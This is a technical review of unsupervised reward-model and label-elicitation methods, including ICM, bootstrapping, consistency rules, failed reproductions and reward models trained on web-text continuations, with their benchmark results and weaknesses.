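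In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement should favour correct labels because the supervision is already in the pretrained model. They define coherence as the logarithm of the joint probability of all the labels, which is the probability of the first label, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Labels with a high joint probability have a short description in terms of what the model has learned. Qiu and colleagues prove that preferring such labels gives the best lower bound on worst-case accuracy among methods of this type, provided that the model's probabilities are the closest available approximation to the process that produced the true labels. Their proof covers learning with some labelled examples, and they offer a conjecture for learning with none.

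ICM's score also differs from joint probability. Suppose the model gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5 on its own, but 0.99 given the other. The joint log probability is log 0.5 + log 0.99 = −0.70. ICM conditions each label on the other and gets 2 × log 0.99 = −0.02, close to the maximum of 0. Its score leaves out the uncertainty about the first label, so a set of labels can score well because the labels make each other likely. This may seldom matter with thousands of examples and a familiar concept, but it shows why a high score doesn't guarantee correct labels.

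### The preference for the sun

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM could not solve, based on a hypothetical preference for poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one in every pair. The model's instructions were just to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

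A supervised model could learn this preference from examples by looking for the word "sun", but ICM cannot learn it because the pretrained model doesn't associate good poems with the sun. Wen and colleagues say that a concept must be "salient" to the pretrained model for ICM to work. ICM therefore cannot teach a reward model preferences specific to one developer or group of users, such as a house style or an unusual safety rule, unless the task description states them.

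Salience is also a matter of degree. In the survey experiments by Mahbub and colleagues, ICM labels gave no significant gain over plain prompting for Nigeria and Russia and did worse for Brazil, but they helped a good deal for Turkey and Jordan. The labels also worked less well with smaller models. On the international survey, only the 70-billion-parameter Llama fully matched gold labels, and the five other models mostly recovered between half and two-thirds of the gain.

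The poem test is a mild form of the problem, because accuracy stays at chance and anyone with a few labels would notice. The problem is worse when another concept is more salient than the intended one. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models political statements and asked whether they were true. Most of the unsupervised methods they tried sorted the statements by political leaning instead, even though the prompt clearly named truth as the target. In place of ICM, which needed too much compute, they used a less demanding method that repeatedly feeds the model's own predictions back as examples. ICM's requirement that labels predict one another gives no obvious protection, since labels that track political leaning would do so very well.

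### Reward models for Claude

The strongest test in the later version of the paper uses the kind of preference data that Anthropic collects for its own products. The researchers trained reward models from two pretrained backbones, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet. They used either 512 or 5,000 pairs, labelled by the scalable variant of ICM or by people working to production standards. They then tested the reward models on RewardBench.

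The unsupervised models improved with both size and data. With 512 pairs, average accuracy was 63% on Haiku and 74% on Sonnet. With 5,000 pairs it was 69% and 79%.

Whether ICM labels do better than human labels depends on how many of each are used. The paper compares 5,000 ICM labels with 512 human ones, and ICM leads by 15.2% on Haiku and 6% on Sonnet. That comparison is reasonable for someone who can afford only a few hundred human labels, but it gives ICM about ten times as many examples. With 5,000 pairs on each side, the unsupervised model is slightly ahead on Haiku and behind on Sonnet.

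Much of the Sonnet result comes from the two hardest parts of the test, Chat Hard and a mathematics set called Math-debiased, where most of the reward models scored close to chance. The exception was the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels, which reached 66%. So on mathematics, the stronger backbone learned something from human labels that ICM did not elicit.

Even the better scores are well below the 88.3 of the judge trained on decoys, though that judge had the advantage of a backbone already tuned with human feedback. A match between two reward models trained on a few thousand pairs is little evidence of whether ICM could match a full production effort.

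### The assistant, and the judge that scored it

Anthropic's researchers then used the two Sonnet reward models, each trained on 5,000 pairs, for reinforcement learning. They trained both policies from the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet for 250,000 episodes on a mix of mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks. The only description of good behaviour given to ICM was the statement "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B".

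The two assistants scored the same on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on the chat categories. The researchers suspect that the human labels were better on mathematics and code, where a careful annotator can check whether an answer is right.

The assistants answered prompts from RewardBench, and the reward model that Anthropic used in producing Claude 4 Opus scored the answers. "Equal on average" therefore means that the assistants received the same average score from one judge, which comes from the same developer and model family as they do. It is hard to know which side this favours. A Claude judge may reflect the same idea of helpfulness that ICM draws out of Claude, but a production reward model may equally reflect the standards of the people who labelled production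 data. Mathematics and code answers could have been tested without a reward model, by checking final answers and running programs, but the paper reports no such test of the assistants.

The result also fits the weak link that Malik and colleagues found between benchmark scores and reinforcement learning performance. The unsupervised Sonnet reward model scored lower on RewardBench, but the assistant trained on it did no worse overall.

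### What changed between the two versions

The June 2025 version made a stronger claim, that both the reward model and the assistant *beat* their human-supervised counterparts. Its experiment differed in almost every respect.

| | June 2025 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone of the reward model | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Backbone of the assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
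| Training pairs | Nearly 400,000 | 5,000 |
| Training episodes for the assistant | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Judge of the assistants | Reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reward model for Claude 4 Opus |
| Unsupervised reward model on RewardBench | Ahead, 75.0 to 72.2 | Behind on average |
| Unsupervised assistant | Won 60% of comparisons | Equal on average, weaker on mathematics and code |

In the June version, ICM labelled only 6,000 of the pairs, about 1.5%. A first reward model was trained on those and labelled the rest, and the final reward model was trained on the whole set. Most of the labels therefore came from ordinary self-training that started from ICM's labels. The reward model and the assistant also had different backbones, which Wen and colleagues described in a footnote as an oversight.

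The assistants in that experiment were weak, too. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. Wen and colleagues expected this, since the released model was trained for much longer, on more data and with a better reward model. The 60% win rate was therefore measured against an assistant far below the standard of the time.

The later version fixes the backbone mismatch and trains the assistants for more than twelve times as many episodes. It no longer lists long inputs as a limitation, because the scalable variant can handle them, but the requirement that concepts be salient remains. The abstract now claims that the assistant matches its counterpart on average, rather than outperforming it, and states that the assistant is weaker in mathematics and coding.

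The two assistant experiments cannot show why the lead disappeared, because too many things changed at once. The comparison of reward models with 5,000 pairs is more informative because only the backbone changed. The stronger backbone did better with human labels than with its own. If that pattern held, ICM would become less competitive as models improved, which is the opposite of what its designers hope for. Two backbones are too few to establish a trend, and the later version of the paper still predicts that unsupervised training will outperform human supervision once models are far better than people at the task. The paper's only evidence for this comes from the task of guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post.

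## Simple baselines, larger label sets and harder data

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same datasets with the same Llama models, and some did nearly as well as ICM, so its results are not strong evidence for its elaborate search.

### The simple methods

All the methods use a pretrained model to judge whether claims are true or false. The prompt contains a claim, such as a solution to a mathematics problem, and the model assigns probabilities to "True" and "False" as the next word. The claim's truth score is the log probability of "True" minus the log probability of "False", and a score above zero counts as "True". The starting point is zero-shot prompting, which shows the model no examples.

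The random-label baseline puts a few training examples in the prompt, with half marked true and half false at random. The labels carry no information, but the examples show the model what the task looks like and which words to answer with. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought accuracy within a point of prompting with gold labels. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, four examples added about 10 and 13 points to zero-shot accuracy.

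**Bootstrapping.** The model's predictions become the examples in its next prompt:

1. The model judges a random part of the training set with no examples.
2. The researchers draw eight of those predictions, four "True" and four "False", and put them in a prompt. The model then judges another part of the training set.
3. The new predictions go into longer prompts. These hold 128 examples when the model judges the test set, or 32 when it produces labels for fine-tuning.

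On GSM8K, accuracy reached at most about 61% with random labels and about 68% with gold labels. Bootstrapping needed at least two rounds to make much difference there. It made little difference on Alpaca, where random labels already worked about as well as gold ones. Keeping only the most confident predictions also helped little after several rounds.

**Consistency.** For each GSM8K question, Shrivastava and colleagues find the solution with the highest truth score. If that score is above zero, they label that solution and all others with the same final answer "True", and the rest "False". On Alpaca, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must get opposite labels, so they label the claim with the higher score "True". They apply these rules only to the training data, because someone using the finished judge may have only one answer to check. The GSM8K rule would also have made the test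 set easier, since each test question has exactly one right and one wrong solution.

For fine-tuning, the model labels 512 examples and trains on them, then the updated model labels the next 512, and so on for three passes through the data.

ICM uses all of these techniques. It starts from a few random labels, puts its own labels back into the prompt and repairs contradictions. Unlike the simple methods, it also scores how well all the labels predict one another.

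### The share of the gap recovered

Shrivastava and colleagues report how much of the possible improvement each method achieves:

share of the gap recovered = (method − starting model) / (gold labels − starting model)

In Wen and colleagues' GSM8K results, the starting model scored about 48. It scored 77.0 with ICM, 67.0 with CCS and 78.1 with gold labels. ICM therefore achieved 96% of the gain from gold labels (29.0 of 30.1 points), and CCS achieved 63%.

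The simple methods recovered these shares, with each range running from the worst dataset to the best:

| Method | Labels used in prompts | Labels used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On GSM8K and Alpaca, even fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels, as long as the researchers enforced consistency first. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore conclude that coming close to gold labels on these datasets is a low bar.

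Coherence may still be useful. Bootstrapping chooses new labels in light of earlier ones, so it can make the labels more predictable from one another without measuring that predictability. Qiu and colleagues analysed a simple version, in which each prediction takes all the earlier ones into account, and proved that it approximates drawing whole sets of labels in proportion to their joint probability. The evidence counts against ICM's explicit search more than against the idea behind it. Commenting on Wen and colleagues' announcement of ICM, the mentor of the follow-up project reported being "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who was also replicating the work, found that consistency mattered much more.

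The search also takes a lot of computation. Each step needs a prediction for every example labelled so far, so a batch of 256 takes at least 33,000 predictions, and doubling the batch roughly quadruples that. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four H200 processors to run one batch with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples per prompt labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

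The scalable variant of ICM, which produced the later Claude results, also leaves out the score. This variant is close to bootstrapping with consistency, so the Claude results are better evidence for methods of that kind than for ICM's original search.

The share of the gap also depends heavily on the two scores that define it. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a stray space. Llama's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the start of the next word, so a prompt that already ends in a space is unusual input, and the model becomes more likely to continue it with a number than a word. Removing the space raised zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with random labels by somewhat more.

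On the task of guessing which blog post a man wrote, Wen and colleagues reported about 65% accuracy for zero-shot prompting and 80% with gold labels. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% and 78%, perhaps partly because of the prompt. A method that scored 77% would recover 80% of the first gap but only 67% of the second. With a three-point gap, a one-point change in the method's score changes the share recovered by about 33 percentage points.

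### When there are more labels to match

Wen and colleagues trained on 2,048 to 2,560 examples per dataset, but GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many examples with gold labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues used the full sets of about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on gold labels gained about 10 points. The unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some fell to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data.

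The collapse happened because the model relabelled the data as it trained, and generating all the labels once, before training, prevented it. But for labels made by bootstrapping or from random examples, the larger set was still no better than the smaller one. For consistent zero-shot predictions, fixed labels did worse than repeated relabelling on the small sets.

The likely reason, which Shrivastava and colleagues also give, is that a short training run mostly brings out what the model already knows, while a longer one can teach it something new. Suppose a model wrongly accepts one kind of faulty solution that makes up 5% of the data. A set of 2,000 examples contains 100 such solutions, and a set of 30,000 contains 1,500. In the larger set, gold labels correct the mistake 1,500 times, but the model's own labels repeat it each time, so the extra data reinforces the mistake if it has any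 effect.

Similar accuracy at 2,000 labels can therefore mean that both methods have reached the same early plateau and only one can improve further. If gold labels took GSM8K accuracy from 78.1 to about 88 and ICM stayed at 77.0, ICM's share of the gap would drop from 96% to 72% without any change in its own accuracy. This example is hypothetical, because Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM on the larger sets, but the Claude reward models show a similar pattern. On Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 ICM labels did better than 512 human labels but worse than 5,000 human labels.

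Comparing the methods at 2,000 labels is still right for some tasks, such as those where each label takes an expert an hour and nobody will collect 30,000. For grade-school mathematics and chatbot answers, large labelled sets already exist, so the same comparison makes the supervised method look weaker than it is.

### An attempt to rerun ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM's results on Alpaca and the blog-post task using Wen and colleagues' released code. The two groups confirmed that the settings matched those of the published experiments. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the blog-post task, accuracy reached about 65% and drifted down to about 60%. Other researchers Shrivastava and colleagues spoke to had similar problems.

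Stopping the search when label accuracy peaked would have produced much better labels, but finding the peak requires gold labels. A hundred would be enough to tell 75% accuracy from 46%, since the sampling error would be about five points. However, a method that needs even a hundred gold labels is no longer unsupervised. Wen and colleagues designed ICM for tasks that people judge poorly, and reliable labels for those tasks might not be available at all.

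Qiu and colleagues had a related problem with their method. When the search favoured coherence too strongly, it settled on a narrow set of answers before exploring enough alternatives, so they used a moderate setting and stopped early.

Other researchers have reported success with ICM. Mahbub and colleagues ran it on four datasets with the same settings, and its labels worked about as well in prompts as gold labels. For example, ICM labels scored 78.7% and gold labels 79.2% on a test of which style of answer a given type of user prefers. They ran each search from several random starting points and kept the labels with the highest coherence score. This protects against a failed run without using gold labels, provided that failed runs get lower scores. They list sensitivity to the settings as a limitation. One of them, Feng, also co-wrote the ICM paper. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, who did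 not work on that paper, used ICM to label moral judgements on three datasets and found that it beat all their pretrained and chatbot baselines.

Wen and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly. As of November 2026, neither of the two comments under the post by Shrivastava and colleagues addressed the failed reproduction, and the revised ICM paper does not mention it. The discrepancy remains unexplained, so the published ICM scores on these two tasks deserve less confidence than their small error bars suggest. The broader finding that a pretrained model can provide useful labels is more secure, because the simple methods also obtained them on the same data.

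### How a consistency rule can leak the answers

The TruthfulQA results have a different problem because their consistency rule is built from gold labels. Shrivastava and colleagues illustrate the resulting label leak with a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all of which are wrong.

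There are 16 ways to label four answers true or false. Logic alone allows at most one answer to be true, which leaves five. The rule based on gold labels leaves only two, all true or all false, because all four answers have the same gold label. A model might correctly identify London as the host of the British government but pick Saint Petersburg as the right answer. The rule would use the model's correct label for London to label Saint Petersburg correctly.

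The rule can help even a model that has no information about the cities. The four answers contradict one another, so marking them all true looks improbable. ICM's search may then mark them all false, which happens to be right.

Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to make their results comparable, so the leak may also have raised their own TruthfulQA scores for methods with consistency. The leak does not explain all of the improvement on this dataset, because prompts with random labels gained about 13 points without the rule, and Wen and colleagues reported that removing the rule made ICM's results only moderately worse.

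### Features that stand out more than truth

These datasets also favour unsupervised methods because the training sets contain roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, every example has a correct label, and no other feature of the text stands out more than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without these advantages.

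The experiments tested prompting methods, including bootstrapping, and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. CCS trains one kind of probe, and another kind uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the activations for "yes" and "no" versions of a claim differ most. The experiments did not include ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model, and they used only Llama 3.1 models from 2024. The results are therefore a reason for caution about unsupervised labels in general, but they do not directly test current reward models.

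In one experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem. In an added sentence, the user expressed uncertainty and mentioned a professor's answer. That answer matched one of the two solutions at random, so it gave no information about which was correct, yet most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. A reward model trained on labels influenced by such mentions of a professor could teach a policy to agree with whatever authority the user mentions.

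The political statements that most methods sorted by leaning came from LIAR, a collection of comments from a fact-checking website. Each comment has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about leaning, every method's predictions agreed more with the political labels than with the correctness labels, as they should. When the prompt was about factual correctness, every method's predictions still agreed more with the political labels, except those of ensembles of PCA probes.

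### Unbalanced data and questions without an answer

Theory gives good reason to expect probes such as CCS to fail on unbalanced data. Preparing the activations involves subtracting the average for all "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and likewise for "no", which is meant to remove the effect of the word itself. But if every solution in the training set is correct, "yes" is always the true answer, and the subtraction should remove the information about truth along with the word. The same applies if every solution is incorrect.

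Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0 to 100%. As expected, CCS and PCA probes did much worse when trained only on correct solutions than on balanced data. When trained only on incorrect solutions, they did as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers. The harmful imbalance, toward correct solutions, is the more likely one on easy mathematics because a strong policy solves most of the problems.

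Bootstrapping also relies on balance, because Shrivastava and colleagues always put equal numbers of "True" and "False" predictions into the prompt. This is sensible when about half of the examples are true, but a developer without labels might not know that proportion.

Other data has no correct label at all. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method should give correct solutions very high truth scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. The researchers measured this with a quantity they call relative confidence:

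relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / [½ Var(maths) + ½ Var(opinions) + ¼ (difference between the two means)²]

Var is the variance of the truth scores. Suppose the mathematics scores have a standard deviation of 2. If the opinion scores have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, relative confidence is 94%. If their standard deviation is also 2, relative confidence drops to 50%, because the method is as confident about opinions as about mathematics. If the two means are also 4 apart, it drops to 25%.

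Some methods ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time, but none of those without labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics, which the researchers attributed to how different the two kinds of text were. Bootstrapping's failure was more worrying, since Canavan and colleagues found that it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Reinforcement learning with such labels could push a policy towards one side of a political question without anyone asking for it.

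### Ensembles and easy labels

If a single probe finds the wrong feature, a large collection may include one that finds the right feature. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, with directions either chosen at random or found by PCA. One way to combine them without labels is to add the probes one at a time and reverse the scores of any probe that disagrees with the ensemble on at least half of the training examples.

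They also tried using labels from a much easier task, deciding whether one number is larger than another. These labels can train a probe directly, in the hope that it will also classify harder claims correctly. They can also be combined with the CCS loss, or used to give probes that do well on the easy task more weight in an ensemble.

Neither approach was reliable. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political feature on LIAR but failed on a set of comments from news sites, where the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit and the ensembles' labels followed toxicity at least as closely. Bootstrapping failed on LIAR but did better on the news comments. Adding easy labels to the CCS loss did not solve the problem on either dataset. Without labels for the real task, a developer would have no good way to know which method to trust.

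A few labels on the task itself may be more useful. Mahbub and colleagues took the three countries where ICM had done worst at predicting survey answers. For each country, they added human labels for the four questions where ICM was least certain of its own labels, then ran the search again with the human labels fixed. Accuracy reached 70% for Nigeria, 61% for Indonesia and 76% for Britain, compared with 42%, 54% and 61% when the four questions were chosen at random. All of these searches used the same random seed, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but four labels per country is very little supervision for such gains.

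## A reward model trained to recognise how web text continues

Decoys, coherent label sets and bootstrapping all rely on a language model to produce the comparisons or the labels. Reward-based scaling, a method from Fan and colleagues, takes both from existing web text. A reward model reads the first part of a text and learns to score its true continuation above continuations taken from other texts. Nobody has to judge the continuations, because the original text shows which one is true. The method works only if a model trained this way also scores good answers above bad ones, which is far from obvious.

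### Cutting pages into comparisons

Fan and colleagues join pages of mathematical web text into one long stream and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens. Each chunk's first 512 tokens serve as the prompt and the remaining 1,024 as the continuation. In the full recipe, each training batch contains 32 chunks. Each prompt's own continuation counts as the chosen answer, and the other 31 continuations in the batch count as rejected.

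Two pages printed in the paper show how much the material varies. The first has a problem about finding the height of a room with a floor of 24 by 48 feet and a space diagonal of 56 feet, followed by the answer, 16 feet, with no working, and then a long list of similar problems about boxes and rooms. The second is from a physics forum, where someone asks what Richard Feynman meant by "no first-order change" in the time light takes, and someone else explains. Recognising the true continuation of the forum page is close to recognising a good answer, but for the first page it mostly means knowing that box problems tend to be followed by more box problems. Because the cuts ignore page boundaries, some "true" continuations must begin on one page and end on an unrelated one.

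Fan and colleagues say the method would work on any kind of text. They chose mathematics because it lets them easily separate gains inside the training domain from gains outside it. They acknowledge that the tight local logic of mathematical writing may make its continuations easier to identify.

Parts of this idea appear in earlier work. ELECTRA, a 2020 language model, learned in pretraining to tell original text from text with some of the words replaced. Fan and colleagues cite it as evidence that natural text contains a usable training signal, although ELECTRA doesn't score whole answers. Using the rest of the batch as wrong answers is standard in contrastive learning, which trains models to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) instead trains a reward model to recognise whether answers come from the same policy.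 That method still needs someone to choose a target policy whose behaviour is worth copying. Web text provides no such target, so any measure of quality has to come from how well the two halves of a text fit together.

### The loss and the centering penalty

The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over every pairing of a true continuation with a false one. If p_i is a prompt, r_i its own continuation and r_j the continuation of another chunk, then

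loss = average over all i and all j ≠ i of −log sigmoid(s(p_i, r_i) − s(p_i, r_j))

In a batch of three, each prompt has one true continuation and two false ones. Suppose that for one prompt the true continuation scores 1.0 and the false ones score 0.0 and 0.5. The true continuation leads by 1.0 and 0.5, which gives losses of 0.31 and 0.47. The false continuation with the higher score produces the larger loss and changes the weights more. The other two prompts add two comparisons each, for six in all.

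The second part of the objective is a centering penalty, which charges the model for scores far from zero:

penalty = average over i of [s(p_i, r_i)² + average over j ≠ i of s(p_i, r_j)²]

total = loss + c · penalty

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the scores could drift. Adding 10 to all three scores in the example leaves the loss unchanged but raises the penalty for that prompt from about 1.1 to 226.

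The penalty also limits how far apart the scores can move. Without it, when the true continuation is easy to spot, the model can always lower its loss further by widening the gap, and it ends up giving extreme scores to noisy text. With the penalty, widening the gap past a certain point raises the total loss. If c were 0.01 and all the false continuations had the same score, the loss would be lowest at a gap of about 3.4. In the actual runs, the gap between true and false continuations levelled off after 1.5 to 2 million tokens with or without the penalty, but it was much smaller with the penalty.

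### How much training 11 million tokens provide

Fan and colleagues train each reward model on 11 million tokens of text, or about 7,200 chunks. This is consistent with the two training sets they released on Hugging Face, which have about 7,000 rows each. One pass through the data takes about 224 batches of 32 chunks. Each batch yields 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons, for a total of roughly 222,000.

That is a lot of comparisons for so little text, but they are not independent, because each of the 7,200 continuations appears once as the true continuation and 31 times as a false one. Fan and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons per batch grows almost with the square of the batch size. But for a fixed amount of text, larger batches mean fewer batches, so the total grows roughly in proportion to batch size. Batches of 8 would give about 50,000 comparisons.

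The figure of 11 million tokens also understates the computation, because the reward model processes every continuation after every prompt, which is 1,024 pairs for a batch of 32. Over the whole run it processes up to 350 million tokens, compared with 88 million for batches of 8. This is still a small amount of computation, but it means that the experiments on batch size also vary the amount of computation.

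### Which parts of the recipe matter

Fan and colleagues tested the recipe by changing one part at a time, with the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B as the backbone. The full recipe uses batches of 32, text from FineMath, cuts that may fall inside a sentence, and the centering penalty. The table gives the gains on RewardBench 2 in points.

| Setting | Mathematics | Safety | Other domains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
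| Full recipe | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batches of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batches of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| InfiWebMath instead of FineMath | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| No centering penalty | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |

These gains are measured at the highest point reached during training. That peak seems to be chosen separately for each column, including the average, which would explain how cutting only between sentences can gain at least 1.7 points in every other column but only 0.8 on average. Finding a peak requires the benchmark's gold labels, and reporting it favours erratic runs, since almost any fluctuating score will rise above its starting point at some moment. Scores for untrained heads on this backbone also vary by a few points between random initialisations. The gains of 0.8 and 1.0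 are therefore hard to distinguish from noise, while the gain of 7.7 probably reflects real learning. Even so, the full recipe brings this backbone to only 36.2, compared with about 25 for guessing.

Increasing the batch size from 8 to 16 helped mostly outside mathematics. A further increase to 32 helped only in mathematics, by 5.4 points, equivalent to about ten of the 183 mathematics prompts.

FineMath and InfiWebMath are collections of mathematical web pages. Fan and colleagues used the subset of each that its makers had rated higher in quality, so the method does involve a judgment of quality, but of web pages rather than answers.

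The centering penalty makes little difference to benchmark scores, but it helps in best-of-N selection. On GSM8K, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, Fan and colleagues measured the best accuracy reached at any N up to 32. Selection with the centered reward model improved it by 5.2 points, compared with 2.8 without centering. This measure understates the benefit of centering at larger N, because accuracy with the uncentered model peaked at a small N and then fell below that of random selection, while accuracy with the centered model rose with N and levelled off.

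Since best-of-N depends only on how the answers rank, centering must change the ranking. Fan and colleagues think centering gives fewer answers undeservedly high scores. A larger N gives such answers more chances to appear, which fits the decline they saw.

### Hard negatives

The choice of where to cut the text affected the average gain most, slightly more than the batch size. Fan and colleagues suggest that cutting inside sentences produces harder negatives, the term in contrastive learning for wrong examples that are easily mistaken for the right one. Every continuation then starts mid-sentence, so the model has to rely more on meaning to identify the correct one.

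It seems just as plausible that cutting inside sentences could make the task easier, by giving the model a grammatical clue. Suppose a prompt ends with "dividing both sides by" and the true continuation starts with "3 gives x = 4". A false continuation that starts with "of the triangle is therefore" would be ungrammatical. A model should make more mistakes in training when the cuts fall inside sentences if Fan and colleagues are right, and fewer if the clue at the join matters more.

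Either way, the extra learning comes from the details around the join, not from the subject of the text, which is about equally easy to recognise wherever the cut falls.

### What recognising a continuation can teach

True continuations and good answers both stay on the subject, keep to the quantities and notation already introduced, and follow from what came before. When Fan and colleagues ran a supervised Skywork reward model on some of their web text, its scores for true and false continuations differed by about 4 points on average. This suggests that a model that can recognise good answers will also reject irrelevant text, but not that the reverse is true. A model that rejects irrelevant text may be unable to tell which of two relevant answers is better, and most of the answers that a reward model has to compare are relevant.

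The training also cannot reward good writing for its own sake. Suppose a model ignored the prompt and scored well-written continuations one point higher than badly written ones. The loss would be 0.31 when the well-written text is the true continuation and 1.31 when the same two texts swap roles. The average is 0.81, which is worse than the 0.69 the model would get by giving every text the same score. Every continuation is true for one prompt and false for the others, so a preference unrelated to the prompt only adds to the loss. This keeps the model from learning crude habits, such as favouring a formal style, but it also keeps the model from learning that clear and careful text is better.

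Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, worked out what a perfect model would learn from comparisons of this type. All five of them had also worked on the web-text method, and the paper adapts it to images and captions. If the false captions have no connection with the image, the ideal score is the pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly two things go together. The same argument applies to prompts and continuations when there is no centering penalty:

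ideal score = log [P(continuation given this prompt) / P(continuation in general)] + a constant for the prompt

Suppose one continuation in 1,000 is about the dimensions of boxes, but 80% of those that follow a box problem are. After a box problem, the ideal score is log(0.8 / 0.001) = 6.7 for a continuation about boxes and −1.6 for one about anything else. If 90% of solutions are correct whatever the prompt, the probability of correctness appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so a correct solution and an incorrect one get the same score. Li and colleagues use a simplified example of this kind to show that a perfect model can learn about topics but nothing about quality.

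Their example assumes that correctness is unrelated to the prompt, which is not quite true of mathematics. An answer of 16 feet is right for the room on the first example page and wrong for most other rooms. It is therefore more common after that problem than in general, so an ideal model would score it higher than an answer of 18 feet.

Training would do little to teach a real model this, however. Once the model recognises topics, the gap between the two kinds of continuation is 8.3 and the loss only 0.0002, so almost nothing is left to correct. It would learn to check the answer only from comparisons in which the false continuation is also about boxes. If every topic made up a thousandth of the text, about 220 of the 222,000 comparisons would pair two continuations on the same topic, or only about 50 with batches of 8. This may partly explain why larger batches help, and it suggests that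 choosing false continuations on similar subjects would help more than adding text.

The run with cuts between sentences gives a rough upper limit for what topic matching achieves by itself. That model could still recognise the subject of a text, but it gained only 4.6 points in mathematics and 0.8 on average. On RewardBench 2, topic matching should help most in the Focus domain, where the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question. The table combines Focus with three other domains. If the combined figure is a plain average, a gain of 30 points in Focus alone would be enough to produce the full recipe's +7.4.

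Topic matching does not explain the 16.1-point gain in mathematics, because all four answers address the same problem. The answers can come from different models, so the reward model might be recognising the style of the stronger ones. The best-of-N result on GSM8K suggests that style is not the whole explanation, since all the candidates came from one policy. But Fan and colleagues sampled those candidates with considerable randomness and a limit of 512 tokens, so some of the wrong solutions will have become incoherent or stopped halfway. A model trained on continuations could score these lower without checking any arithmetic. The reward model may be detecting incoherent reasoning, which is useful, but the results don't show that it can find a mistake in a fluent solution.

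Results with images also suggest that a reward model learns little of use when it can pick the right answer by topic alone. When Li and colleagues used only captions of other images as false answers, their model got 99% of its training comparisons right but scored lower on a reward benchmark than the untrained backbone.

### Why scores on safety questions rise

A reward model trained only on mathematical text gained 5.4 points on safety, though there was no obvious reason to expect an improvement. Malik and colleagues built each item in the safety domain from one correct answer, which declines the request, and three incorrect answers, which comply. Answers that comply usually stay closer to the subject of the request, so topic matching should, if anything, have lowered the score.

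Length is a more likely cause. Refusals tend to be short, so a model that preferred short answers would do well on these items. All the continuations in training have 1,024 tokens, so the reward model never learns how to treat length, and how it reacts to short answers is a matter of chance. Li and colleagues found this problem in their image models. On a safety test, one model scored 99.8% and a larger one trained with the same recipe scored about 19%, because they favoured opposite lengths. Scoring the safety items by length alone would show how much of the web-text models' gain comes from length.

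In a further experiment, Fan and colleagues trained three versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama on the same collection of labelled preferences. The results seem at first to show that the reward model had learned something real about safety.

| Starting model | Mathematics | Safety | Other domains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama | +19.7 | +8.1 | +1.6 | +6.5 |
| After training on web text | +21.4 | +24.4 | +2.0 | +10.4 |
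| Instruction-tuned Llama | +19.4 | +22.6 | +7.8 | +13.1 |

The web-text model learned about three times as much about safety from the labels as the plain pretrained model did, and slightly more than the instruction-tuned one. But its safety score fell when the labelled training began and only later rose above its starting point. This seems to suggest that the model unlearned an earlier tendency and learned safety from the labels, rather than building on what it already knew. Part of the advantage may also be that its scoring head was no longer random when the labelled training began. Giving the head a short warm-up on an unrelated task before the labelled training would test this.

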